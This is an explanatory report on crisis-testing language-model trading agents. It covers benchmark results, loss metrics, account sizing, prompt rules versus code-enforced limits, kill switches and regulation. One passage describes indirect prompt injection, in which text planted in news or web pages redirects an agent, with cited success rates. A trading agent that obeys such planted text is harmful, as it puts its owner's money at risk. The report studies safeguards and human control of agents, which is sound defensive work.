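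Statistical similarity also doesn't guarantee a useful test. *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* (2026) measures a "compatibility gap", the difference between a hedging strategy's risk in the synthetic market and in the real one. Strategies trained on synthetic data tended to do worse in real markets when this gap was larger, even though the data were statistically just as realistic. An evaluator can apply this by running a few simple strategies of the agent's type through both a real crisis and a synthetic version of it. If a trend-following rule loses 10% in the real crisis and 2% in the synthetic one, the synthetic crisis is probably too easy for a trend-following agent.

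Severity is harder to judge. SIFMA's *Assessing the Empirical Validity of the Federal Reserve's 2026 Global Market Shock* calls the Federal Reserve's proposed shocks to trading portfolios implausible, partly because they exceed historical norms. The banks that take the test benefit from milder scenarios, and limiting shocks to the size of past moves would have ruled out XIV's collapse. Still, the objection is partly valid, since any agent fails if the shock is large enough. Testers can report results at several levels of severity so that they don't have to defend a single one.

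### News for a crisis that never happened

An agent built on a language model may also need headlines, company reports and central bank statements. The safest approach is to write a dated timeline of events first, then derive both prices and news from it. The Federal Reserve's scenario is a model for this, because one story about a loss of risk appetite explains its falling stocks, rising credit spreads and lower interest rates. In its guidelines, the Basel Committee also asks for a narrative and variables that are consistent with each other.

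Small changes in the text can determine what the agent does. In Wang and Saxena's tests, Luna never traded when the prompt contained only prices and its position. When they added one headline about a regulator investigating the company, Luna sold in 77% of cases. If a synthetic path contains a 12% crash while the headlines describe a quiet day, the evaluator can't tell whether an agent that holds its stocks is ignoring the prices or trusting the news. Mistimed headlines are just as harmful, because a headline that reports a rebound before it happens tells the agent what prices will do.

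Resampled prices need new text for the same reason. Joining a block from 2020 to one from 2017 would put lockdown headlines next to reports of a booming economy.

Old headlines can also let a model rely on its memory of what happened. Wang and Saxena showed Gemini a false news report from 2013 that had briefly moved the market. When the text named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases and recognized the report as a hoax in most of the others. When they replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

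The text should include what a real investor would see, such as conflicting reports, irrelevant company news and official responses that fail at first. The same price path is also worth running with and without news. In rta-bench-1, Wang found agents earned as much without their headlines as with them, so news may add less than a developer expects.

The evaluator should choose the measure for this comparison before the first run. *Macro Control and Capability Evaluation of Black-Box World Models* (2026) used five measures to score the effect of news in simulated markets of language-model agents, and two of them reversed the sign of the effect.

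## Reading the results of a crisis test

A crisis test produces a daily record of the account's value and holdings. Most summaries reduce that record to a total return and a Sharpe ratio, which can hide the crisis completely.

SPY's ordinary-looking gain of 17.2% in 2020 combines a fall of 33.7% with a gain of about 77% over the rest of the year (0.663 × 1.77 ≈ 1.17). An evaluator should therefore split the test at the market's peak and low and calculate the return for each part.

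The split also shows how an agent got its result. The table uses six runs from Wang's benchmark with names and dates hidden, three by GPT-5.6 Luna and three by Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agents' figure for the rest of the year is an estimate from their average returns.

| 2020 | SPY | Average of six agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Peak to low (February 19 to March 23) | −33.7% | −16.6% |
| Rest of the year | +77% | about +29% |
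| Full year | +17.2% | +7.9% |

The agents lost half as much as the market but gained less than 40% as much. Someone who saw only the first row would think the agents had handled the crash well.

### What to measure

No single number describes how an agent behaves in a crisis, because each measure misses something.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Return in each phase | Change in the account from the market's peak to its low, and from the low to the end | Losses and recoveries within a phase |
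| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall from a peak to the next low | How long the loss lasted |
| Time to recovery | Days from the account's peak until it regains that value | Recoveries that take longer than the test |
| Mean loss on the worst days | Average of the worst 5% of daily returns | A long series of small losses |
| Share in stocks | Value of stocks divided by value of the account, every day | Which stocks the agent held |
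| Alpha | Return left after market and style exposures | Changes in exposure during the test |
| Spread between runs | Differences between repeated runs of the same test | How results differ in other crises |

The mean loss on the worst days and the drawdown complement each other. An account that loses 0.2% every day for 250 days ends up 39% lower, although its worst daily loss is only 0.2%. In a three-month replay, the worst 5% of days are only about three days, so it also helps to report the worst loss over five consecutive days.

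Time to recovery matters most to someone who may need the money. An agent that sells near the low and buys back late can take much longer to recover than the market.

A short test can understate how long a drawdown lasts. Li and colleagues report that FinMem's longest drawdowns lasted 210 days on average when it traded stocks with strong recent gains, compared with 150 days for FinAgent. Each of their test windows lasted a year, so a drawdown that continued past the end of a window would appear shorter than it was. An evaluator should report such a case as "not recovered by the end of the test".

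The Sharpe ratio is a poor measure of performance in a crisis because, when the average return is negative, higher volatility brings the ratio closer to zero. An account that loses 20% with a volatility of 20% has a ratio of −1.0, while one that loses 20% with a volatility of 40% has a ratio of −0.5. The second account has the better ratio, although it lost just as much and took more risk.

### Six models in three markets

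Wang's benchmark is unusually useful because the paper lists the result of every run. The table shows average returns for the 48 blind runs and three simple alternatives across the rising market of 2026, the slow decline of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. In each period, GPT-5.6 Luna had six runs, Gemini had four, Llama had three, and each Claude model had one.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
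| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| All 56 stocks, equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

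Timing explains much of the agents' performance in 2020. Their average share in stocks fell from 69% at the market's peak to 14% at its low and had risen to only 42% by the end of June, so they missed much of the rebound. The trend-following rule returned 67.4% because it held winning stocks for months, though survivorship bias in the stock list also raised its return.

In a separate study on nine stocks and index funds, Wang let three models sell short. Short selling raised their average return by 9.0 percentage points in 2022 but lowered it by 14.4 points in 2020, because the models opened their short positions after the crash. The stocks they shorted in 2020 beat SPY by an average of 2.2% over the next five trading days.

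### Skill or cash?

The results for 2022 are the best evidence in the agents' favor. All six models lost less than SPY on average, and five of them also lost less than the trend-following rule. That is a benefit for an investor who mainly wants to avoid large losses, whatever the reason for it.

But the reason for an agent's result matters for predicting how it will do in the next crisis. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the best result of 2022, gaining 1.4%. It made only four trades all year and had a beta of 0.01, so most of its gain was probably interest on cash.

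To separate the effect of holding cash from the effect of the agents' decisions, one can compare the agents' returns with those of a portfolio that keeps a steady share in stocks. That portfolio's return is roughly the agents' average share in stocks multiplied by the market's return, leaving out interest on cash.

| Period | Average share in stocks | Steady share of SPY | Steady share of the 56 stocks | Agents' average return |
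|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 57% | +6.9% | +6.5% | +5.5% |
| 2022 | 44% | −8.2% | −5.5% | −4.0% |
| 2020 | 49% | +8.4% | +19.6% | +8.8% |

The 56-stock column is the fairer comparison, because the agents could buy only those stocks. In 2022 the agents did 1.5 points better than a steady portfolio, and interest on the cash would explain about half of that. In 2020 they did about 11 points worse. Their low share in stocks therefore protected them in the slow decline, but changing that share during the crash and rebound probably cost them a lot.

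The choice of benchmark can reverse the conclusion. Compared with a portfolio that holds a constant share of SPY, the agents look skillful in 2022 and about average in 2020. An evaluator should choose the benchmark before the test, and the benchmark should hold the same assets the agent could buy.

### Alpha when exposure changes

None of Wang's 91 runs had a significant alpha, but this is weak evidence about any single run. A typical run's alpha had a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent would have needed an alpha of roughly 14% a year to pass the test.

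The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the agents' decisions probably added nothing. Wang also compared every trade with trades in random stocks from the same sector on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, where 50 means no skill.

A full-year regression is also unreliable in a crisis because it assumes that the agent's beta stays constant. Suppose an agent holds only an index fund and cash. It has 70% in the fund while the market falls 30%, then 20% while the market gains 40%. It loses 21% and then gains 8%, which sum to −13%. The market's returns sum to +10%, so if the regression estimates a beta of 0.5, it attributes +5% to market exposure. The remaining −18% appears as alpha, although the agent never picked individual stocks.

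This may explain part of the poor alphas in 2020, which averaged −8.4% a year for Luna and −9.2% for Gemini in the blind runs. An evaluator who has the agent's daily holdings can avoid the problem:

return from market exposure = yesterday's closing share in stocks × today's market return

In the example, this adds up to −13% over the test, which leaves none of the agent's return to be explained by stock selection. If the agent's stocks move more or less than the market, the evaluator can also multiply by their beta. Comparing the total with the total for a constant share of the portfolio invested in stocks shows how much the agent gained or lost by timing.

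### Two decades of stock trading

The FINSABER tests by Li and colleagues cover far more years than rta-bench-1. At the start of each year, FINSABER picks stocks from the companies then in the S&P 500, including ones that later left the stock market. Each strategy trades each stock in a separate account, and FINSABER averages the results.

The table combines two of its tests. Returns and drawdowns come from accounts trading five randomly chosen stocks a year, while the Sharpe ratios are averages over several ways of choosing stocks. The bear-market column covers only 2008.

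| | Annual return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio, bull years | Sharpe ratio, bear year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 35.1% | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 28.1% | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | 24.2% | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The two agents did worse than buying and holding in both rising and falling markets. This result casts doubt on the short tests that had made them look good. Three simpler methods had positive Sharpe ratios even in 2008, which suggests that a more complex agent is not necessarily better in a crisis. One of these methods, Turn of the Month, holds stocks only for a few days around the end of each month.

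The paper wrongly describes FinAgent as "halving the bear-market shortfall relative to Buy and Hold". FinAgent's ratio of −0.38 is worse than buy-and-hold's −0.28. The description would make more sense as a comparison with FinMem, whose ratio was −0.97.

Sharpe ratios alone can't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the agents are too cautious in bull markets and too aggressive in bear markets. Moving half of an account into cash halves both its return above the risk-free rate and its volatility, so the ratio stays the same. An agent that kept 90% of its money in cash throughout 2008 could therefore have the same ratio as one that was fully invested. To find out whether the agents took too much risk, an evaluator would need to know how much of their money was in stocks during that year.

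The averages are also of little use for judging a whole portfolio. Each account traded one stock, so the 35.1% drawdown is an average across separate stocks. In a portfolio, falls at different times partly cancel out, but this happens less in a crisis because most stocks fall together.

### Results from milder declines

KTD-Fin, the benchmark for Chinese stocks, shows that an agent can lose heavily without a market crisis. Zhu and colleagues ran ten language models from January 2024 to April 10, 2026, with names and dates hidden. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese stocks, rose 36.9% over that period, and five of the ten agents beat it.

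Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 8.3% but had a drawdown of 49.7%, the largest of the ten agents. The smallest was 15.6%. None of 18 conventional machine-learning models that picked stocks from price data had a drawdown above 21.8%. The language models tended to buy volatile stocks with strong recent moves, while the conventional models preferred quieter ones, which probably explains part of the difference. The study doesn't report the index's drawdown, so readers can't tell how much of each loss came from the market.

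Zhu and colleagues also split each agent's return into market, style and stock selection. The market contributed between 29.5 and 42.5 percentage points, and style between 11.8 and 29.2. Stock selection contributed 0.2 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and was negative for the other nine agents, with the lowest at −77.8 points for Kimi K2.6. As in Wang's results, positive total returns came mostly from exposures that a cheap fund could provide.

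The same benchmark has ten shorter windows of about 43 trading days, chosen to represent different regimes. The index fell 6.5% in the worst one, so none tests a severe decline from start to finish. From March 3 to May 9, 2025, the index returned −1.1%, but Zhu and colleagues describe that window as V-shaped. The return between two dates can hide a fall between them, as it did on a larger scale in 2020.

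*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also covers the tariff crash of April 2025. It gave 13 language models $100,000 each to trade 20 large US stocks from March 3 to June 30, 2025, and averaged three runs per model. Holding equal amounts of the stocks returned 0.4%, with a drawdown of 15.2%. The models returned between −2.8% and 2.5%, with drawdowns of 11.2% to 14.9%.

Every model had a smaller drawdown than the market portfolio. But the models started in cash and could buy gradually, while the market portfolio was fully invested from the first day, about five weeks before the low. Starting in cash may explain some of the difference. The percentage of each model's portfolio held in stocks each day would show how much.

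The paper's abstract reports that most models struggled to beat the returns from buying and holding, but its results section reports that most succeeded. The results section is correct, since eight of the 13 models had higher returns. According to Ren and colleagues, the first version of the paper found that most models failed and a revised version found that most succeeded, so the abstract may be out of date.

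Kimi K2 beat the comparison portfolio by only 1.5 percentage points, less than the 1.7-point standard deviation of its returns between runs. Changing the number of stocks affected returns more. Chen and colleagues found that the same model lost 4.6% with five stocks, gained 3.2% with ten and lost 0.5% with 30.

DeepFund tested agents as the market moved, so they could not have remembered the outcome. Ren and colleagues report that only one of its nine models made money over 24 trading days in which the S&P 500 fell 6.9%, which is far from a crisis. An agent with half its money in an index fund would also have lost about 3.5%, so it is more useful to check whether each agent lost more than the share of its money in stocks would explain.

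Following the rules doesn't guarantee small losses either. In PortBench, another benchmark in Ren and colleagues' survey, models that obeyed every rule still had large drawdowns under stress. Evaluators should therefore report rule violations and losses separately.

### Why 100 reruns are still one crisis

Each crisis test should be run several times because a language model's decisions vary between runs. In Wang's study, two blind runs of Gemini on 2020 data returned 5.6% and 20.8% with the same seed, though the code had changed slightly between them. An investor who uses the agent will experience only one run, so the worst run matters as much as the average.

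More runs give a better estimate of how the agent does in that crisis, but not of how it does in others. Two kinds of variation affect the average result:

standard error = √(variance between crises / number of crises + variance between runs / total number of runs)

Suppose the standard deviation of an agent's true result is 12 percentage points between crises, and that of its runs within one crisis is 4.6 points. The second figure is about what the average gap of 5.2 points between Wang's seeds implies.

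| Test | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One crisis, one run | 1 | 12.9 points |
| One crisis, 100 runs each | 100 | 12.0 points |
| Four crises, three runs each | 12 | 6.1 points |

Running the same crisis 100 times instead of once hardly improves the estimate, while testing four crises halves the error with far fewer runs. The 12-point variation between crises is an assumption. Estimating it from data requires at least two crises, so rerunning 2020 alone isn't enough, however many runs are used.

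The same is true of a pass or fail result. If an agent passes all 100 runs of the 2020 crash, its chance of failing another run of that crash is below about 3% at 95% confidence. But it has passed only one crisis, so if crises are independent draws, its failure rate across them could still be as high as 95% at the same confidence.

Testing more models on the same period doesn't solve the problem. Wang calculated the confidence interval for the average alpha by treating the 18 combinations of model and period, rather than the 91 runs, as independent. This is more careful, but all six models traded the same three periods, which Wang acknowledges "are only three markets", so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

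### A scorecard for GPT-5.6 Luna

The scorecard below uses Wang's data on Luna, which has the most runs. Unless marked otherwise, the figures come from Luna's six blind runs in each period. The table marks figures that the paper gives only for Luna and Gemini combined.

| Measure | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Return, 2020 crash and rebound | +0.9% on average; −7.6% to +6.1% | Far behind SPY (+17.2%) in every run |
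| Return, 2022 slow decline | −3.7% on average; −7.2% to +4.1% | Much better than SPY (−18.6%), mainly from holding cash |
| Return, 2026 rising market | +7.8% on average; +1.5% to +16.1% | Behind SPY (+12.1%) in five of six runs |
| Loss from peak to low, 2020 | 16.6% (average with Gemini) | Half of SPY's loss; the maximum drawdown is at least this large on average |
| Time to recovery, 2020 | Two of six runs ended the year below their starting value | Slower than SPY, which reached a new high by August |
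| Mean loss on the worst 5% of days | To be calculated from the daily account values | Needed before setting a daily loss limit |
| Share in stocks, 2020 | 90% at the peak, 11% at the low (average with Gemini) | Sold during the crash |
| Alpha, 2020 | −8.4% a year on average; negative in all six runs | None significant; bad timing may account for part of it |
| Beta, 2020 | 0.30 blind; 0.71 with real names | Takes much more market risk when it knows the companies |
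| Independent crises | One crash and one slow decline | Both before the model's training cutoff of February 2026 |

Luna seems to invest cautiously in a slow decline but time its trades badly in a sudden crash. Its 2022 result would probably carry over to another slow decline if it again held mostly cash, but the scorecard doesn't guarantee this.

The difference in beta matters most for live trading. A live agent sees company names, so its beta would probably be closer to the named runs' than to the blind runs'. Its loss in a similar crash could be well above 16.6%. Before relying on that figure, an evaluator should also calculate the peak-to-low loss in the named runs, even though the model may remember the crash.

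## Deciding what the agent may do with real money

After the tests, someone has to decide how much money to give the agent. The calculation starts from the largest loss the owner can accept and the agent's loss in its worst crisis test:

largest share of capital = loss limit / (crisis loss × safety margin)

Suppose an investor has $100,000 and can accept a loss of 10%, and the agent lost 40% in a crisis replay. Without a safety margin (a margin of 1), the investor can give the agent at most 10 / 40 = 25% of the money, or $25,000. If the same crisis came again, the agent would lose $10,000, which is the most the investor can accept.

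### Choosing the crisis loss and the margin

The crisis loss should be the account's fall from its peak to its low in the worst run of the worst crisis. For a language model, the runs compared should include those with real names.

The next crisis may be worse than any in the tests. If crises are random draws from the same population, the chance that the next one hurts the agent more than any of the n tested ones is 1/(n + 1), or 20% after four crises. Multiplying the 40% loss by a margin of 1.5 raises it to 60% and reduces the account to about $16,700. The 1.5 is a judgment, and running the agent through severe synthetic crises is a good way to check it.

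| Crisis loss, including the margin | Largest account for an investor with $100,000 and a 10% loss limit |
|---|---|
| 20% | $50,000 |
| 40% | $25,000 |
| 60% | $16,700 |
| 100% | $10,000 |

The last row is the right one for an agent that could lose everything. An agent that borrows or sells options can lose even more, as Lo's imaginary fund would have, and leave its owner in debt to the broker.

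The formula assumes the rest of the money is in cash. If the investor also has $20,000 in an S&P 500 fund, a 34% fall would cost $6,800 and leave only $3,200 of the loss limit for the agent. With a crisis loss of 60%, the agent's account could then hold at most about $5,300.

The account also needs trimming after good years. If the $25,000 account doubles while the other $75,000 stays in cash, a 40% loss costs $20,000, or 16% of the total. Topping up the account during a decline can also increase the loss. If the 40% loss comes as four falls of 12% and the owner restores the account to 25% of the total after each one, the total loss is 11.5%, compared with 10% without topping up.

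The agent may not be worth using. If it manages $16,700 and beats an index fund by one percentage point a year, it earns an extra $167, which might not cover the cost of running the model. An agent that broke its own limits in a replay shouldn't get even a small account, because its measured losses are then a poor guide to what it might do.

### Structured Alpha

The calculation is only as accurate as the crisis loss used in it. Allianz Global Investors, a US asset manager owned by the German insurer Allianz, ran the Structured Alpha funds, which traded options, mainly on the S&P 500. By the end of 2019, about 114 institutional investors, including pension funds for teachers and bus drivers, had invested more than $11 billion in them.

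According to the SEC (2022), the fund's managers altered the risk reports they sent to investors. One report gave the loss in a market crash scenario as 4.15% instead of 42.15%, because someone had deleted the 2. In another case, they changed a one-day loss from 18.26% to 9.26% by halving the 18.

The funds lost more than $5 billion in the crash of March 2020. Some lost over 90% of their value, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Allianz Global Investors U.S. LLC* (2023). The company admitted to defrauding investors and agreed to pay more than $1 billion to settle the SEC's charges. It and its parent also agreed to pay over $5 billion in restitution. The company and two of the three managers charged agreed to plead guilty.

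An investor with a 10% loss limit who believed the 4.15% figure could have put all their money into the strategy. The true figure would have allowed 24% of it, or 16% with a safety margin of 1.5. In a fund that lost 90%, the 16% holding would have cost the investor about 14% of their money. Even with an honest stress test and a reasonable margin, the loss would have exceeded the limit by about 4 percentage points, compared with 80 if they had invested everything.

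A summary is easy to alter, so an evaluator should ask for the daily account values behind it and recalculate the loss. Better still, the evaluator can rerun the replay or ask someone who earns nothing from selling the agent to do it.

### Starting with a small account

The investor can then give the agent its money in stages. The agent might first place simulated orders on live data, then trade a tenth of its maximum (about $1,670 in the example), and only later the full $16,700.

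These early stages mainly test whether orders arrive as intended, whether trading costs match the backtest, how the agent reacts when the broker rejects an order, and whether the off switch works. A hundred orders without an error are encouraging, but the true error rate could still be about 3%. Profits in these months are no reason to raise the maximum, because they almost certainly come from a period without a crisis.

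A change to the agent can make the old tests irrelevant. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, published guidance for supervisors called *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, replace a data feed, change a risk threshold or start trading a new type of asset. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large change that nobody has tested.

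Published agents change in this way. Wang and Saxena found that 12 of 15 published designs had reported results with GPT-4-family models, but four of the seven with released code now come with settings for much newer models. TradingAgents uses GPT-6 Sol by default, so someone who downloads it today gets a different agent from the one originally backtested.

Parts of an agent may also be missing or inactive in its released code. QuantAgent's code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes. FinMem's code includes a risk-averse mode but never activates it.

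### Limits in the prompt

The easiest way to limit a language-model agent is to write a rule in its prompt. Wang tested such rules with GPT-5.6 Luna on nine stocks and index funds. Wang ran each rule twice in each of the three market periods and compared the results with those of the same agent without the rule. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Rule in the prompt | Share in stocks | Maximum drawdown | Return |
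|---|---|---|---|
| At least 30% cash in uncertain or risk-off markets | −30.3 | −9.4 | −5.6 |
| At least 30% cash at all times | −36.7 | −12.7 | −4.2 |
| At least 50% cash at all times | −49.6 | −18.4 | +0.1 |
| Sell a stock 8% below its purchase price | −10.4 | −5.0 | −4.9 |

The cash rules consistently reduced the share held in stocks and the drawdown. The stop-loss's effect on drawdown was less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of −11.8 to +1.1 points. None of the changes in return was statistically significant.

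The average return also combines very different results from different markets. The permanent 30% cash rule raised the return by 11.9 points in the slow decline of 2022 but lowered it by 21.4 points in 2020, when the agent missed part of the rebound. A set of four risk rules, including the first and last in the table, raised returns by 7.3 points in an earlier pilot with three models but lowered them by 7.5 points in the later study. Such rules are a way to reduce risk, but there is little evidence that they make money.

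Luna followed the cash rules, but not precisely. Keeping 30% in cash requires an agent to cut its stocks by at most 30 percentage points, even if it was fully invested before, but Luna cut them by 36.7 on average. Luna erred on the side of caution, but six pairs of runs are too few to conclude that its next error will also be cautious.

A prompt is also open to interference, because an agent that reads news or web pages may come across text written to change its behavior. This attack is called indirect prompt injection. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which it succeeded 10.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests covered general-purpose agents, so the rates for trading agents could be quite different.

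### Limits outside the model

A limit outside the model is ordinary code that checks each order before it reaches the broker. Suppose stocks may make up at most 70% of the account and already make up 65%. If the agent tries to put another 10% of the account into stocks, the code rejects the order or reduces it to 5%, regardless of the model's reasoning.

Wang and Saxena looked for such limits when they applied FARSIGHT to the 15 designs. Two experts rated each design on four aspects of robustness: noticing a crash early, reacting quickly, containing losses and recovering afterwards. They gave no credit in 39 of the 60 ratings and full credit in none. No paper described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to answer.

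They then examined the seven designs with released code. None of that code enforced a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, the stop-loss is only a number that the model writes in its report.

The missing limits are less serious because none of the seven releases can send an order to a broker. They are research prototypes, and their developers may have expected users to add the limits. But if a user connects one to a brokerage account and adds nothing else, the agent's only safeguards are the model's own decisions.

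Speed is another reason to enforce limits outside the model. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes to make a decision, so it could make at most one during the worst five minutes of the 2010 flash crash.

The prompt should state the agent's limits, and the code should enforce them. If the prompt leaves out a limit, the agent may keep sending orders that the code rejects, or end up with half of a hedge. The code should also add up related orders, since an agent could otherwise get around a $5,000 limit by placing ten orders of $1,000.

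### When a stop makes things worse

A loss limit can either sell the agent's holdings or freeze its trading, and the results can be very different. A stop-loss that sells everything after a 20% fall would have worked well in the 2007–2009 crisis, when the S&P 500 fell a further 46%. In 2020, the same rule would have locked in the loss unless the agent bought back in time.

Selling is more dangerous when many agents do it at once. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, a rule that froze each agent after a 3% loss kept the 400 agents from deepening the crash. A 3% stop-loss made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each round of sales triggered the next. One small account wouldn't move the price, but its stop-loss could still sell at the bottom of a crash that other people's stop-losses caused.

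Wang and Saxena conclude that a hard limit should halt the agent's trading rather than sell its holdings. That works in their simulation partly because the price always recovers. A fully invested agent that froze after a 20% loss in 2008 would have seen its loss grow to 57%. Freezing also doesn't protect an account with borrowed money, since the broker can sell the holdings to meet a margin call.

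Neither kind of stop can replace keeping the agent's account small. A stop-loss can also fail when prices jump past it, as XIV's did in February 2018. An agent with 17% of the investor's money and no debt can't lose more than that 17%, even if every stop fails. For such an agent, a freeze is the better automatic response to a malfunction, and the owner can decide separately whether to sell. For an agent that borrows, the limits have to reduce its positions well before the broker does.

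Automatic freezes can also interrupt trading in ordinary markets. Wang and Saxena tested one that blocked new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. With 400 agents following DeepSeek's pattern, it triggered an average of 0.6 times per calm hour, or 0.2 times with a looser threshold. With Gemini's pattern, the averages were 2.4 and 1.5. Freezes this frequent would be a nuisance for an agent that trades every few minutes but would hardly matter for one that trades weekly.

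### Warning signs and who may stop the agent

The tests also show which conditions the agent has faced. An owner can record the range of each important measure across all the replays and set an alarm for when the live market or the agent moves outside that range. The thresholds below are examples.

| Warning sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility | VIX closes above its highest close in the tests | No new purchases until the owner has reviewed the account |
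| Trading costs | Average cost of the last 20 orders is above the crisis cost in the replay | Stop trading the affected assets |
| Behavior | Share in stocks or weekly turnover is outside its range in the replays | Freeze the agent |
| Losses | Half the crisis loss used to set the account size | Review; freeze at the full amount |
| Data | Prices are late, missing or absurd | Freeze the agent immediately |

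An alarm based on market data can come too late in a fast crash, so the account should be small enough that the owner can bear the loss without a warning. If the account reaches the full crisis loss, the assumption behind its size was wrong, and the owner should go back to testing before trading again.

The owner, a second trusted person and the automatic limits should each be able to stop the agent without anyone's approval. Only the owner should be able to restart it or loosen a limit, and only after finding out what happened. The agent should have no access to the settings.

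ESMA similarly advises that a firm using another company's trading algorithm should be able to suspend it without that company's consent. ESMA also distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but can be overridden, from hard blocks, which the trader can't override alone. Changing a hard block should involve the firm's risk and compliance staff.

Private investors can apply the first of these rules by checking that they can cut off the agent's access at the broker, without going through the agent's developer. Testing this during the small-account stage also shows what happens to open orders. Large institutions may be no better prepared. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks had no kill switch for AI models or no procedure for reporting their failures.

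### What the rules require

Bank regulation offers the closest precedent for requiring a backtest to include a crisis. Before 2008, banks that used their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses could rely on recent data, so a few quiet years lowered the requirement. In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second value-at-risk calculation based on 12 months of severe stress. Its later standards base the main measure of loss on a stress period, which banks must identify by searching data going back to at least 2007. The standards take effect through national rules and apply only to banks.

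*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (European Commission, 2017), which the UK has kept in its own rulebook, requires investment firms to set out how they will test a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The tests must ensure that the algorithm "continues to work effectively in stressed market conditions" and that the firm can switch it off if necessary. The regulation doesn't specify a crisis that the tests must include.

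The regulation also requires an annual stress test. ESMA explains that the firm's systems should be able to handle twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. The test does not measure losses, so a firm could pass it with an algorithm that would lose all its money in a crash. If those six months were calm, twice their highest volume may also be less than the volume in a crisis.

The US SEC's 2020 marketing rule covers backtests in advertisements by registered investment advisers. An adviser must have policies to ensure that a backtest is relevant to its intended audience, and must give that audience enough information to understand the assumptions, risks and limitations. The rule doesn't require the backtest to include a crisis. A developer who sells trading software without being an investment adviser may not have to follow the rule.

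US bank regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends testing models on data from other periods and monitoring them as market conditions change. But it is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, isn't enforceable, and excludes generative and agentic AI, including language-model trading agents. It probably also excludes some simple rule-based agents. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for public comments on AI models, including agentic AI.

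| Rules | Who has to follow them | Do they require a crisis test? |
|---|---|---|
| Basel market-risk standards | Banks, through national rules | Yes, for calculating capital |
| EU and UK algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms | In general terms; no specific crisis |
| SEC marketing rule | Registered investment advisers | No |
| US model-risk guidance | Nobody; written for large banks | No |

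None of these rules requires private investors to test their own agents on a crisis, but their brokers may have duties. ESMA says that when one party's algorithm generates an order and another party executes it, and only one of them is an investment firm, that firm is responsible. This seems to make an EU broker responsible for a customer's agent, but ESMA's example involves two companies, and its guidance isn't binding. The EU's AI Act doesn't currently classify AI trading as high-risk.

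### Regulators' statements in 2026

Regulators' public statements in 2026 have focused more on the danger to markets than to each agent's owner. In March, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee asked for further work on agentic AI in payments and financial markets (*Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In April, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. It said it was running simulations to find out whether AI agents might all sell at once in a crisis (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

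In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the bank's deputy governor for financial stability, raised the possibility of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Breeden also said that existing rules were not designed for autonomous agents and that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic. In the US, according to Wang and Saxena, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions in June about AI agents trading in similar ways.

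Professional firms still seem cautious. Breeden said in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. St. Clair (2026) reported in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* that in November human traders described agentic traders as "a long way off" and mentioned the risk of rogue agents. By contrast, many Robinhood customers had already opened agentic accounts. So the investors most willing to let an agent trade often have no legal duty to test it and no risk department to test it for them.
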